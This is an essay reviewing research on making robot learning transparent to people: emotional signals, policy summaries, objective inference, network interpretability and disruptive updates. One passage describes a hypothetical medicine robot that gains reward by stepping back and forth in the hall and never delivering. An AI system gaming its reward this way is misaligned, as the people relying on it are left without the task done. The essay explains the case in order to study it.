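| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

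The robot would show strong joy at the first delivery, half as much at the second, and hardly any by the fourth, even though its performance had not got worse and every delivery earned the same reward. Broekens and Chetouani see this decline as support for the theory, because human joy also fades with repetition, and they show the same decline in a simulated agent learning to navigate a maze of 100 squares. But a resident who doesn't know the theory could easily think that the robot has lost interest or that something is wrong.

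Suppose a second robot has learned to leave the medicine on a chest of drawers, which earns a reward of 0.4. Its estimate has settled at 0.4, and it no longer explores. Each delivery earns exactly the reward it predicted, so its error is zero and it looks as calm as a robot that has learned to leave the medicine on the bedside table. The signal shows whether an estimate is changing, and in which direction, but not whether the behaviour is good.

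The signal also helps less than it seems to with the problem Broekens and Chetouani start from, which is telling exploration from a mistake. If a robot knows accurately what both places are worth and tries the chest of drawers once more as exploration, it gets the 0.4 it expected and its face shows nothing. An observer could tell this from a settled mistake only if the robot also expressed something else.

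Broekens and Chetouani describe a scenario in which a robot's emotional expressions show its owner that it is learning. A new household robot wanders around a bedroom, and its owner thinks it is lost. The robot looks happy as it wanders, distressed when the owner pulls it away and fearful when the owner persists, so the owner works out that it is learning and leaves it alone. But this robot earns an internal reward for reducing its own uncertainty, so exploration itself produces the positive errors that it expresses as joy. Without such a reward, a robot that wandered around and found nothing useful would not look happy.

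The theory treats hope and fear as anticipated errors. To display them, the robot needs a model that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can simulate a few steps ahead and check whether they would bring a positive or negative error. In a simulation that Broekens and Chetouani summarise, an agent on a slippery slope beside a cliff produced a stronger fear signal the closer it was to the edge, and also when it simulated more possible futures. Displaying fear therefore warns an observer before the error happens, which displaying joy or distress cannot do.

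Broekens and Chetouani present this as a proposal and list its difficulties. A long run of negative errors might be easier to understand if the robot expressed it as frustration rather than distress. An expression needs time to appear and fade, while errors can occur at every step. People may also expect an emotion to affect what the robot does. Someone who sees a robot that looks frightened will probably assume that it is about to avoid whatever frightens it, but the designer may have connected the error only to the robot's face.

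### Do people read these signals correctly?

In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) had 23 participants teach iCub, a child-sized humanoid, to point at coloured balls in a set order. Participants used a joystick to give feedback between −100 and +100, and each had two sessions. In the mechanical session, iCub only pointed. In the expressive session, it also looked at a ball before pointing, moved its hand about in mid-air when uncertain, and changed its facial expression according to the temporal-difference error.

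On average, people began giving feedback halfway through the mechanical robot's pointing movement, but during the expressive robot's glance, before its arm moved towards the ball. They also rated the expressive robot as more likeable (p = 0.037), more human-like and more capable of joy (both p = 0.0001). The researchers conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher, but their measurements do not establish this. The early feedback shows that people knew which ball the robot would point to next, mostly because of its gaze. The questionnaires measured how human, likeable and capable of feeling the robot seemed, not what people understood about its learning.

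When iCub hesitated, with its hand hovering, people pushed the joystick towards negative values, strongly if it was about to choose the wrong ball and slightly even if it was about to choose the right one. Matarese and Sciutti suspect people saw that the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. But if a robot counts that feedback as reward, hesitating before a correct choice lowers its estimate of that choice, so movements meant to show people how the robot is learning interfere with that learning.

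*Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the research by Matarese, Sciutti and Rea, reports that teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive. It also reports that movement revealed the robot's internal state better than facial expressions did, and that people sometimes mistook a display of uncertainty for a different action. The researchers identified a reliable time window for recording feedback, which could help a robot ignore reactions to its hesitation.

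Researchers at the University of Naples had 28 people rate a humanoid robot's emotional gestures online (Rossi, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2021). *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, then used such gestures in a teaching game with 28 participants. Each participant chose a secret code of two coloured balls and scored the robot's guesses from −3 to 3. For half of the participants, the robot responded to the scores with joy or sadness. For the other half, it also showed hope or fear as it pointed, depending on how settled its estimates were.

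About three-quarters of the people who saw the additional emotions believed that the robot had learned from their feedback, compared with half of those who did not see them (p = 0.18). In the same two groups, 78% and 64% thought the robot had understood what to do next (p = 0.65). The researchers call this a slight increase in transparency, but with 14 people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because a person can believe that a robot has learned without knowing what it has learned.

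The emotions also meant something different from those Broekens and Chetouani had proposed. The Naples robot showed hope when an update changed its estimate by 10% or less and fear when the change was larger. For the deliveries in the table, it would show fear at the second and third, where the estimate rises by 50% and 17%, and hope at the fourth, where it rises by 7%. Under Broekens and Chetouani's proposal, a robot would look pleased at the second and nearly blank at the fourth. The robot that always uses the chest of drawers would look hopeful under the Naples rule. Someone who had learned to read robots that follow one scheme would misread robots that follow the other, which supports Broekens and Chetouani's call for a common standard.

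Words are, in principle, less ambiguous than gestures. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues gave a robot "inner speech", short remarks to itself that depended on the size of its temporal-difference error. The remarks described how the learning was going, not why the robot took particular actions. Over a video link, 108 people watched Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, learn to move two cubes between three pillars. A third heard inner speech, a third saw facial expressions, and a third got a mixture. Participants were asked to press a stop button once they believed the robot had learned the best way to reach the arrangement they had chosen.

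People who heard inner speech stopped after fewer rounds of training than people who saw facial expressions (p = 0.046). The researchers take this as evidence that speech was more transparent, but a robot that keeps remarking "I am doing great" might make people stop sooner whether or not they understand it better. Stopping early is only an advantage if the robot has finished learning. The better measure of whether people could follow the learning is the gap between when they pressed the button and when the table of Q-values converged, and this gap did not differ between the conditions. The p-value is also close to the usual limit of 0.05, and the result would not be significant after the standard correction if the researchers tested all three pairs of conditions.

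The script has no phrase to tell people that the robot has finished learning, which is when they most needed help. When the error was between zero and a billionth, the robot said either "Not bad" or "I am learning in baby steps". A robot that has finished learning has an error of about zero, so it would keep saying these phrases, as would a robot that had settled on a poor solution. People would have had to infer from the repetition that the learning was over.

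*The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) examined whether a robot's emotional signals changed how people taught it. In the study, 61 people taught three colours to NAO, a small humanoid robot. The teacher named a colour, NAO changed the colour of its eyes, and the teacher said whether it was right. One group taught a robot that showed no emotions, and another taught a robot that acted out joy, distress, hope and fear in poses and words. For a third group, the robot also named the colour it was hoping for or afraid of.

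The emotions made no detectable difference to how fast the robot learned, which colours people chose or how they divided their time between new and familiar colours. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant result was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the plain one (p = 0.034). The researchers conclude that such emotions neither help nor hurt on simple tasks. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, so it is safer to conclude only that the emotions had no large effect.

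Their explanation of the result is more useful than the result itself. A teacher can keep track of three colours without looking at the robot's face. The emotions also gave the teacher nothing to act on, because a robot that is afraid of red still has to learn red. And since the teacher chose every colour, the robot never started anything on its own that the teacher might want to prevent. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens recommend testing the signals on harder tasks, with a robot that has some autonomy and emotions that indicate how the teacher could help. The medicine robot would meet these conditions, because if it looked afraid at the top of the stairs, the resident would have a reason to step in and time to do it.

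### How misreading the learner changes the teaching

A person's wrong idea about a robot's learning matters more when that person is also teaching the robot. In the study with 34 observers, the researchers also asked them after each clip how they would help the robot learn the task better. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analyses the 204 answers and presents a model of teaching decisions called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is something in the robot's behaviour that prompts a person to step in, and an objective is what the person wants to achieve. A signal is how they communicate it, such as praise, advice or a demonstration. A strategy is their general approach, which may be to coach the robot, re-engineer it, make its task easier or leave it alone.

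People's objectives reflected their picture of the robot as a human-like learner. Some wanted to give it a map of the room or tell it where the dirt and the vases were. This would help a person, or a robot that could use a map, but a table of Q-values can't store one, so the teacher would have to change the robot's software or find another way to help. Other people wanted to remove some of the vases. The robot would then learn faster, but its habits would fit a room with fewer vases, and its behavior might surprise the owner when the rest were put back.

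Robots can also misread why people give feedback. Observers judged the robots by whether they completed the task, but they also compared each robot with its own earlier behaviour, so a clumsy attempt could count as progress and earn encouragement. A good human teacher treats a beginner the same way, but the same action may then earn praise in the first week and a complaint in the third. Broekens and Chetouani cite a similar finding by MacGlashan and colleagues, that people's feedback depends on the policy the learner is following at the time. A robot that treats feedback as a fixed measure of an action's quality will take the complaint to mean that the action has become worse.

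A more damaging mismatch arises when people use reward to communicate what they want, while the robot tries to accumulate it. Experiments by Ho and colleagues, described in a 2025 paper by Hilpert and colleagues, found that people use reward this way and continue to do so even when it hinders the learner. Suppose a resident gives the medicine robot 1 point for every step towards the bedroom and nothing for a step back. The resident means "yes, that way", but the robot adds up the points. It can earn a point for every two moves by stepping forwards and backwards indefinitely, while delivering the medicine would end the points. A resident who sees the robot shuffling in the hall may think it needs more encouragement, and more points would strengthen the habit.

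TOSS is a model based on how people imagined they would teach a robot. They never had to wait for a robot to respond or saw a suggestion fail. The researchers chose this design because teachers in live experiments quickly adapt to the robot's quirks and lose their natural approach. As a result, the model is better at describing how people would start teaching than how they would continue.

In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 papers on experiments in which people taught robots. They compared when each robot updated what it had learned with when its teacher would have seen signs of an update. A robot may not learn from the session, or it may learn once at the end, after each episode, or continuously. The patterns they found are tentative because they inferred what teachers perceived mainly from each experiment's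 design and took the papers from one survey's reference list.

Some of the robots convinced people they were learning when they were not. In an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, a robot's gaze gave the impression of continuous learning while its internal model stayed the same. Teachers changed their demonstrations in response. Across robots of this kind, they exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing, though this could not affect what the robots did later. This is a risk for designers because people can take a robot's gaze as a sign of learning whether or not it is learning. Dallas and colleagues warn that such cues can lead teachers to overestimate what a robot knows.

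The opposite happens when real learning is invisible. In the reviewed experiments where robots learned only after the teaching ended, people tended to give redundant demonstrations because they couldn't see which ones the robot still needed. Something similar could happen to the remote workers who rescue packing robots. Since only the next version learns from their corrections, the robot may make the same mistake ten minutes after a worker has corrected it. A worker who thinks the correction failed might repeat it all afternoon and fill the training data with duplicates.

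A false impression of when a robot learns can also lead people to teach it better. Hou and colleagues compared two robots that both learned only at the end of a session. One stayed in place between demonstrations, while the other moved to a new position each time, which made it seem to be learning as it went and choosing what to practise next. People who taught the moving robot cared more about giving it varied examples, and it performed better as a result. Better teaching therefore does not by itself prove that people have followed the robot's learning.

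## How can people find out what a robot has learned?

Someone who has followed a robot's learning closely may still not know what it will do at the top of a staircase. They would need to know its policy, which determines what it does in far more situations than anyone has time to watch. Most methods therefore show only part of the policy, such as a few examples of behaviour or a sentence about when the robot takes a particular action.

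### By-product or by design

Habibian and colleagues divide these methods by whether their designers meant them to communicate. A person who corrects a robot, rates its attempts or answers its questions also sees how it behaves between lessons. If they push a robot arm towards the table and feel it push back, they may infer that it hasn't learned where to go. The review calls this implicit communication, and it is mostly a side effect of methods designed to make the robot learn efficiently. Efficient learning can even reduce this communication, since a robot that needs only three corrections gives its teacher few chances to see what has changed.

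Explicit communication is a signal that designers add on purpose. Some designers build the policy in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree. Others train an ordinary neural network and extract something readable from it afterwards.

The review includes an experiment that compared the two. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a simple chair, moving it by hand to the right place when it went wrong. The arm had already trained on a few demonstrations, but not enough to do the whole task. Each person taught it under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the arm's movements. In the second, a monitor also showed the points the arm had learned to reach as coloured spheres, green where it was confident and red where it was not. In the third, an augmented-reality headset displayed markers in the workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person's wrist when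 the arm approached a point it was unsure about. To measure confidence, the researchers trained several networks on the same corrections from different random starting points, and counted the arm as unsure wherever the networks disagreed by more than a set amount.

When people saw only the arm's movements, they misread which chair leg it was trying to assemble 35% of the time. One person "corrected" an arm that was reaching for the left-most leg by moving it to the right-most one. Nobody made this mistake with either display (a monitor, or a headset with a wristband). The arm was also more accurate after people taught it with the monitor than without a display (p < 0.05), and more accurate still after they taught it with the headset and wristband (p < 0.001 against the monitor). People found both displays easier to interpret than movement alone, though several preferred the monitor because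 the headset was heavy.

These are large effects for 12 people, but they concern a narrow kind of knowledge. The displays showed where the arm was about to go, so people hardly had to infer which leg it was heading for. The researchers did not ask them to predict what the arm would do with a different chair. According to the review, the arm also averaged the outputs of several networks in the two display conditions but used a single network in the other. Averaging can reduce errors by itself, so it may account for some of the gain in accuracy, though it wouldn't explain why the headset did better than the monitor.

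### Showing the situations that matter

Those displays helped people who were already working with the arm. Somebody deciding whether to use a robot at all needs an overview of its policy, and a minute of video may contain nothing but uneventful driving down a corridor. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations where the choice of action makes a big difference. They call a situation s critical if

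max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and the average are over the available actions, and t is a threshold that the designer chooses. Suppose that in the open hall the medicine robot's Q-values are 8 for keeping left and 7.8 for keeping right. The average is 7.9, so the difference is only 0.1. At the top of the stairs, its Q-values are 8 for turning back and −12 for going on. The average is −2 and the difference is 10. With a threshold of 5, the summary would include the stairs and leave out the hall.

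Because the calculation uses the robot's own estimates, it can expose mistakes in them. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical, and a passenger who sees this may decide not to ride in it. The car also fails to treat someone crossing the road elsewhere as critical. That mistake is harder to spot, because the passenger has to notice that a situation is missing from the list.

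The first of two experiments suggests that people often don't notice when a set of critical situations leaves one out or includes one that doesn't belong. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people invented sets of critical situations for a program that plays Pong, a simple video game in which paddles hit a ball back and forth. People trusted the program much less if it made a wrong move in one of these situations (p < 0.0001), but a missing or wrongly included situation made no significant difference. Almost half of those who had seen the program play correctly in the critical situations would still have taken over from it in similar ones.

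In the second experiment, 60 people compared two neural-network policies for driving a simulated car, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Some people saw ten critical situations from each policy, some saw a minute of driving, and some saw random situations. Only those who saw critical situations chose to take over from the less-trained policy significantly more often (p = 0.001). They also trusted it less, but that difference was not significant.

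A robot that learns by imitation may have no Q-values to put into the formula. A designer can instead look for situations where the policy strongly favours a few actions. This doesn't work for policies that do so in every situation, because every situation would then look critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their policies to act as randomly as they could without losing much reward.

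Isolated moments can also be hard to piece together. Amir and Amir choose moments by the gap between Q-values and show short stretches of behaviour that pass through as many important situations as possible. Habibian and colleagues note that showing many situations in such a summary can overload people, while showing only a few may misrepresent the policy.

### Asking when the robot does something

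A summary can also describe the situations in which a robot takes a given action. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions such as "When do you inspect a part?" The system matches the question to a sentence template and searches for the situations in which the robot's policy produces that action. It then looks for a logical combination of ready-made descriptions, such as "the part is the wrong size", that fits those situations, and turns that combination into a sentence.

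For the medicine robot, the designer might supply two descriptions, one for whether the hall is clear and one for whether the living-room door is open. Suppose the robot's policy is as follows.

| Hall | Living-room door | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Open | Takes the living room |
| Blocked | Open | Takes the living room |
| Clear | Shut | Takes the hall |
| Blocked | Shut | Waits |

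If a resident asks when the robot goes through the living room, the answer is "when the living-room door is open". This answer leaves out the hall because the hall doesn't affect that choice. If she asks when the robot waits, the answer has to describe both the door and the hall.

Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written rules, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning, and presented it partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. The review describes later work by Brawer and colleagues that lets people respond to the robot. For example, someone can tell the robot not to inspect parts because of their size, and it temporarily changes its behaviour.

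A one-sentence description of what a robot has learned can cover more situations than a set of examples, but it can only use terms that somebody has supplied. If the robot's route depends on the colour of the carpet and the designer provided no terms for carpets, the system has to describe the route some other way. If the light happens to change how the carpet looks, the resident might be told that the robot takes this route "in the morning", which would be wrong on a cloudy day.

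### Inferring the robot's objective

People could predict how a robot would behave in unfamiliar places if they understood what it was trying to achieve. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car choose examples of its driving that would reveal its objective, meaning the trade-offs in its reward. A passenger would need to understand only the general trade-off, for example that the car prioritizes a quick journey over keeping its distance, not the exact reward.

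Suppose the resident considers two possible objectives for the medicine robot. A hurried robot loses 1 point for each second of the trip, and nothing else affects its score. A careful robot also loses 1 point per second, plus another 5 for each second it spends within a metre of a person. She starts by giving each objective a probability of 0.5.

First she sees the robot cross an empty hall in a straight line. Both objectives favour the straight line, so she still gives each a probability of 0.5.

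Next, suppose someone is standing in the hall. The robot can drive straight past in 10 seconds, 2 of them close to the person, or take a 14-second detour that keeps well away from them.

| Objective | Cost of driving past | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 10 | 14 |
| Careful | 20 | 14 |

The robot takes the detour. An observer who reasoned exactly would rule out "hurried" at once, because a hurried robot would have driven past. Real people can't always tell whether a path is the best one for a given objective or only close to it. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of a less exact observer, all of which use Bayes' rule:

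P(objective | path) ∝ P(path | objective) × P(objective)

In one model, P(path | objective) is proportional to e^(−λd), where d is the average distance between the path and the one the objective would have produced, and λ sets how strongly the observer counts that distance against the objective. For "careful", d is 0 and the term is 1. If the detour is on average 1.5 metres from the straight path and λ is 1, the term for "hurried" is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. Multiplying each term by 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.11, and dividing by their sum gives 0.82 for "careful" and 0.18 for "hurried". A second detour like the first would raise "careful" to 0.95.

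The robot can run the same calculation in advance for every situation it might show and pick the one that would most increase the probability of its true objective, so it would never pick the empty hall.

Huang and colleagues tested this by showing people examples and then asking them which of four possible paths the car would take in a new traffic situation. The analysis covered 161 people across the different observer models. In theory, an exact observer could identify the objective from a single example. People did significantly better with examples chosen by the best of the less exact models (p = 0.025). In that model, an observer discards an objective only if its path looks clearly different from the one they saw. But people did not do significantly better with these examples than with randomly selected ones (p = 0.23).

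The researchers found a likely reason in how people generalised. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. When the car would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. After the researchers added examples so that every type of manoeuvre appeared, the chosen examples outperformed the random selection (p = 0.049), though the difference would probably not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

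### What a few examples leave open

One-sided examples mislead people, as the case of the medicine robot illustrates. The robot loses 1 point for each second of travel, and it twice took a detour that added 4 seconds but avoided 2 seconds close to a person. The resident can infer that its penalty for closeness is more than 2 points a second, but not how much more. Suppose that in another corridor the detour takes 40 seconds, while driving past still takes 10, with 2 of them close to somebody. A robot with a penalty of 5 points a second would drive past, because it would lose 20 points that way and 40 on the detour. A robot with a penalty of 20 would take the detour, because it would lose 50 points by driving past. The resident would need to see what her robot does in the long corridor to tell which kind it is, since both would make the same detours in the hall, however many she watched.

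Any method that relies on a few examples shows only part of what a robot has learned. A policy that depends on just ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open, has to cover 1,024 combinations of them. Ten examples show about 1% of these combinations. People have to guess a rule for the rest, and usually more than one rule fits the examples they have seen.

A robot's objective is harder to guess while the robot is still learning. Huang and colleagues assume that the car always does what is best for its objective, but a learning robot sometimes explores. The resident might take an exploratory detour as evidence that the robot is careful.

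### Teaching people with wrong examples

Better teaching might help people generalise from examples. In mathematics lessons, pupils who explain and correct wrong answers often do better on later tests. Narayan (2025) tried this in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, with the policies of two simulated robots on small grids: a taxi that delivers a package and a robot that can ride a skateboard. Features such as mud appeared as plain coloured shapes, so people couldn't rely on common sense about them.

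All 39 participants watched the same demonstrations and took practice tests on new grids, with feedback. A control group of 14 only predicted the robot's route. Another 13 also explained their predictions in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes came from mistakes people had often made in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud because they underestimated the penalty for crossing it.

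Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people came back for another 24 to 36 hours later. Both groups that wrote explanations got slightly more routes right on the second test than on the first, and the control group got slightly fewer right. These differences were not significant (p = 0.590). Nor were the differences in regret, which is how much reward a person's route loses compared with the robot's best one (p = 0.234). The groups also did not differ significantly on either test alone. The data therefore don't support the thesis's abstract, which says that the findings suggest better retention. With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

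The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mostly about what the robot gained or lost from features of the grid, and only 2 mostly copied what they had seen before. This fits Huang and colleagues' assumption that people try to infer an objective. Those 15 also tended to predict the robots better, but people who are good at the task may simply reason this way, in which case teaching others to do so might not help.

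### A sentence with every movement

A robot could reduce the need to generalise by describing its next move in each situation it meets. The model by Wulff and colleagues does this by treating movement as a kind of language. The researchers divided the range of possible movements into small intervals and gave each its own symbol, so the model could write a movement in the same string as a sentence. The model works from a camera image and a long-term goal. They trained it on recordings of a robot arm pushing objects around a table, with captions for each step.

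Researchers tested a model that produces both sentences and movements by comparing its output with captions and recorded movements it had not trained on. After extra training on questions about robot scenes, it matched the direction of the recorded movements better than a model that produced movements alone, scoring 0.16 against 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The researchers take this as a sign that transparency can improve a robot's actions. But 0.16 is still very low, and without the extra training the advantage disappeared at the same level of detail.

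The descriptions scored about 0.53 out of 1 for word overlap with the captions. This probably understates their quality, because a description scores lower if it uses "move" where the caption uses "place". More seriously, as Wulff and colleagues acknowledge, nothing guarantees that the description matches the movement. The model could describe a push to the left and produce one to the right. Its language and movement scores don't measure whether the two match, and the evaluation had no human participants who might have noticed a mismatch.

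### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine a robot's neural network directly to find out what it has learned. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined two models, OpenVLA and π0. Some layers of these networks add up fixed lists of numbers, called value vectors, in proportions that depend on the input. For each vector, the researchers identified the words it made most likely. Although the models produce only movements, many of their vectors corresponded to recognisable concepts, including "slow" and "up".

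To find out whether the concepts affected behaviour, the researchers fixed the strength of selected vectors while the model was running. In simulation, strengthening "fast" vectors produced movements about 28% larger on average than strengthening "slow" ones. On a real arm, strengthening "low" vectors made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and had more effect than adding the word "low" to its instructions. Strengthening "high" vectors made little difference. In a second task, strengthening "slow" vectors also reduced the size of the movements the model proposed, but the arm did not carry them out.

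*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports steering robots without retraining them, both in simulation and on hardware. Its simple predictors read a robot's state and actions from the network, but their accuracy varied with the model and the data.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the robot uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that the models' grounding, the link between words and what is in the scene, was more than 99% readable from their internal activity. It traced the problem to a later part of the network, which produces actions. An engineer who checked only whether the robot had registered the word "cup" could wrongly conclude that it would reach for the cup. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines the action-producing parts of two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.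 One of its techniques is activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes.

For now, this work helps engineers much more than users. The methods require access to the network's internal activity, and someone has to interpret the lists of words or numbers they produce. Häon and colleagues offer their method to robotics practitioners, and they measured how the robot moved rather than how well anyone understood it. A manufacturer could perhaps turn the "slow" vectors into a slider on a home robot. The resident could then slow the robot down, but she still wouldn't know when it would slow down by itself.

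Learning adds a further difficulty because Häon and colleagues found that a vector's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time. A group of vectors labelled "slow" may also mix moving carefully with being stuck. An engineer would have to check the labels again after an update before relying on the slider. The researchers compared one model before and after further training on robot tasks, and found that the training mainly changed which movements the vectors favoured, with only a modest effect on ordinary words. Such a comparison can indicate roughly where in the network an update acts, but it doesn't identify the situations in which the robot will now behave differently.

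## How can people's understanding keep up with a robot that keeps changing?

Suppose the resident has correctly worked out that the medicine robot goes through the living room whenever the door is open. Her mental model will go out of date if the robot learns that the hall is quicker, or if its maker installs a policy trained in other people's homes.

A robot can also lose skills. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of adjustable numbers, so training it only on new examples can overwrite the values that made it good at the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A table of Q-values is not prone to it, because each entry changes separately. People don't usually forget where the plates are when they learn where the cups go, so a resident who has just taught the robot something new is unlikely to recheck what it already knew.

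Exploration can cause the opposite mistake. If the robot tries the hall once to find out how good that route is, it will probably be back in the living room the next day. The resident's description of its habits is still right, and revising it after one odd trip would make it less accurate.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell, by inspecting a system, why its current version responds to an input differently from an earlier one. Hatherley's examples are diagnostic systems in hospitals, where two copies of a system can also come to behave differently if each hospital updates its copy on its own data. Similarly, a carer who visits two flats with the same model of robot might find that what she learned about the robot in one is wrong in the other. Hatherley argues that these systems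 differ from human experts who change their minds without notice, because a colleague can ask the experts why, and because a minor update can change a machine-learning system's behaviour dramatically.

### When a better robot makes things worse

Suppose a carer has worked with the medicine robot since the summer. By 9 November 2026 she knows that it sometimes fails in the morning, when the hall is busy, but never in the evening. She therefore checks the bedside table every morning but not in the evening. That night the maker installs an update, after which the robot handles busy halls well but sometimes fails in dim light.

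| Version | 60 morning deliveries | 40 evening deliveries | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 9 November | 10 fail | None fail | 90% |
| From 10 November | None fail | 5 fail | 95% |

The robot now fails five times instead of ten, but the resident is worse off because the carer, who used to catch every failure, now misses them all. Her prediction that the evening medicine would arrive was correct on 9 November, but by the next day it was no longer safe to rely on.

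In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring this kind of disruption with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here the old version got 90 deliveries right and the new one gets 85 of those right, so the score is 85/90, or about 0.94. The score would be the same if the five new failures fell on mornings when the old robot had succeeded, but the carer would then catch all five. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define an update as compatible with a particular person's mental model only if it adds no errors in cases where that person trusted the system and the old version was right.

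They tested the effect of updates with a game for online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an AI named Marvin labelled a box as defective or not. A worker who accepted the label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. A worker who got the correct answer another way gained nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its label earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

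Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and their teams did better. For others, the update introduced new errors, and their teams did worse than teams whose AI had not changed. These workers had to relearn where Marvin failed before their performance settled again. The carer would probably take longer to adjust, because she may not hear about a missed tablet for days, while workers in the game found out after every round whether they had been right.

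Ordinary retraining can introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples and another from 5,000. The second was more accurate overall, but it was right in only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised this share, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility with the old model and accuracy by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some people. To do this for the medicine robot, the maker would need to know which deliveries each carer leaves unchecked.

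### What people learn over repeated sessions

The best evidence on how people interact with a robot that really learns comes from *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023). Sixty students each had five sessions, usually about a week apart, with Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot. In each session, they taught it the names of five household objects, then asked it to point to objects it had learned in that session or earlier ones.

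The researchers gave the robot one of three learning methods. The first trained a network only on the current session's objects, and with it the robot found about 50% of the objects people asked for in the first session, 30% in the second and 25% after that. The second method, designed to limit forgetting, stayed at about 50% throughout. The third stored all earlier images and retrained on everything, but its accuracy fell from about 60% to 45% in the third session. Results varied widely between participants under every method.

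When the robot forgot objects, people's ratings of its trustworthiness, competence and usability fell significantly over the sessions, but the effort they reported did not change. Participants didn't find any version of the robot very trustworthy or competent, even when it remembered more.

For transparency, the researchers had the robot's tablet show the camera image with a box around each object. People could see what the robot saw, but they had to test it to find out which objects it still recognised. In later sessions, many people with the forgetful robot tested it more on new objects than on old ones. They may have learned to avoid the objects it had forgotten, and testing it this way also made the robot look more accurate than it was.

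Expertise might not have helped much. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) analysed 200 sessions with 40 people and the same type of robot. Experts and non-experts taught it differently, but teaching style had no effect on how well the robot performed.

People can get used to a faulty robot if its faults stay the same. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid grew over several sessions despite a constant error rate. In another, by Benford and colleagues, professional dancers gradually came to trust a robot that had seemed unpredictable, as they learned to anticipate its patterns. Workers in Bansal's game could likewise compensate for weaknesses they knew about. When a robot learns, people may lose this ability to anticipate its faults, even as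 it makes fewer mistakes.

Trust ratings don't show whether people's predictions are right. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes a planned study that would measure this more directly. Over three visits to a realistic home, people who care for older adults will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms, and the researchers will compare how well each person thinks the robot performs with how well it actually performs. The paper has no results yet.

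### Showing people what an update changed

People who know that a robot has changed still have to decide whether the change is good. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the researchers picked the pre-trained policy that best matched the person's corrections and offered it as an update. In a group that received every update automatically, with just a text notice, the agent's average score across 18 boards rose in only 65% of cases.

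The other participants watched the old and new versions side by side and could reject the new one. One group saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse on average, people who saw the board with the largest score difference correctly rejected the update 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance.

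Replaying the corrected board did help people judge that board. When an update had improved the agent there, they recognised this 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the contrasting board. They also rated the replay higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A user may therefore be satisfied with the less useful comparison. A replay of a busy morning would show the carer a clear improvement, but she would need a replay of a dim evening to see the problem.

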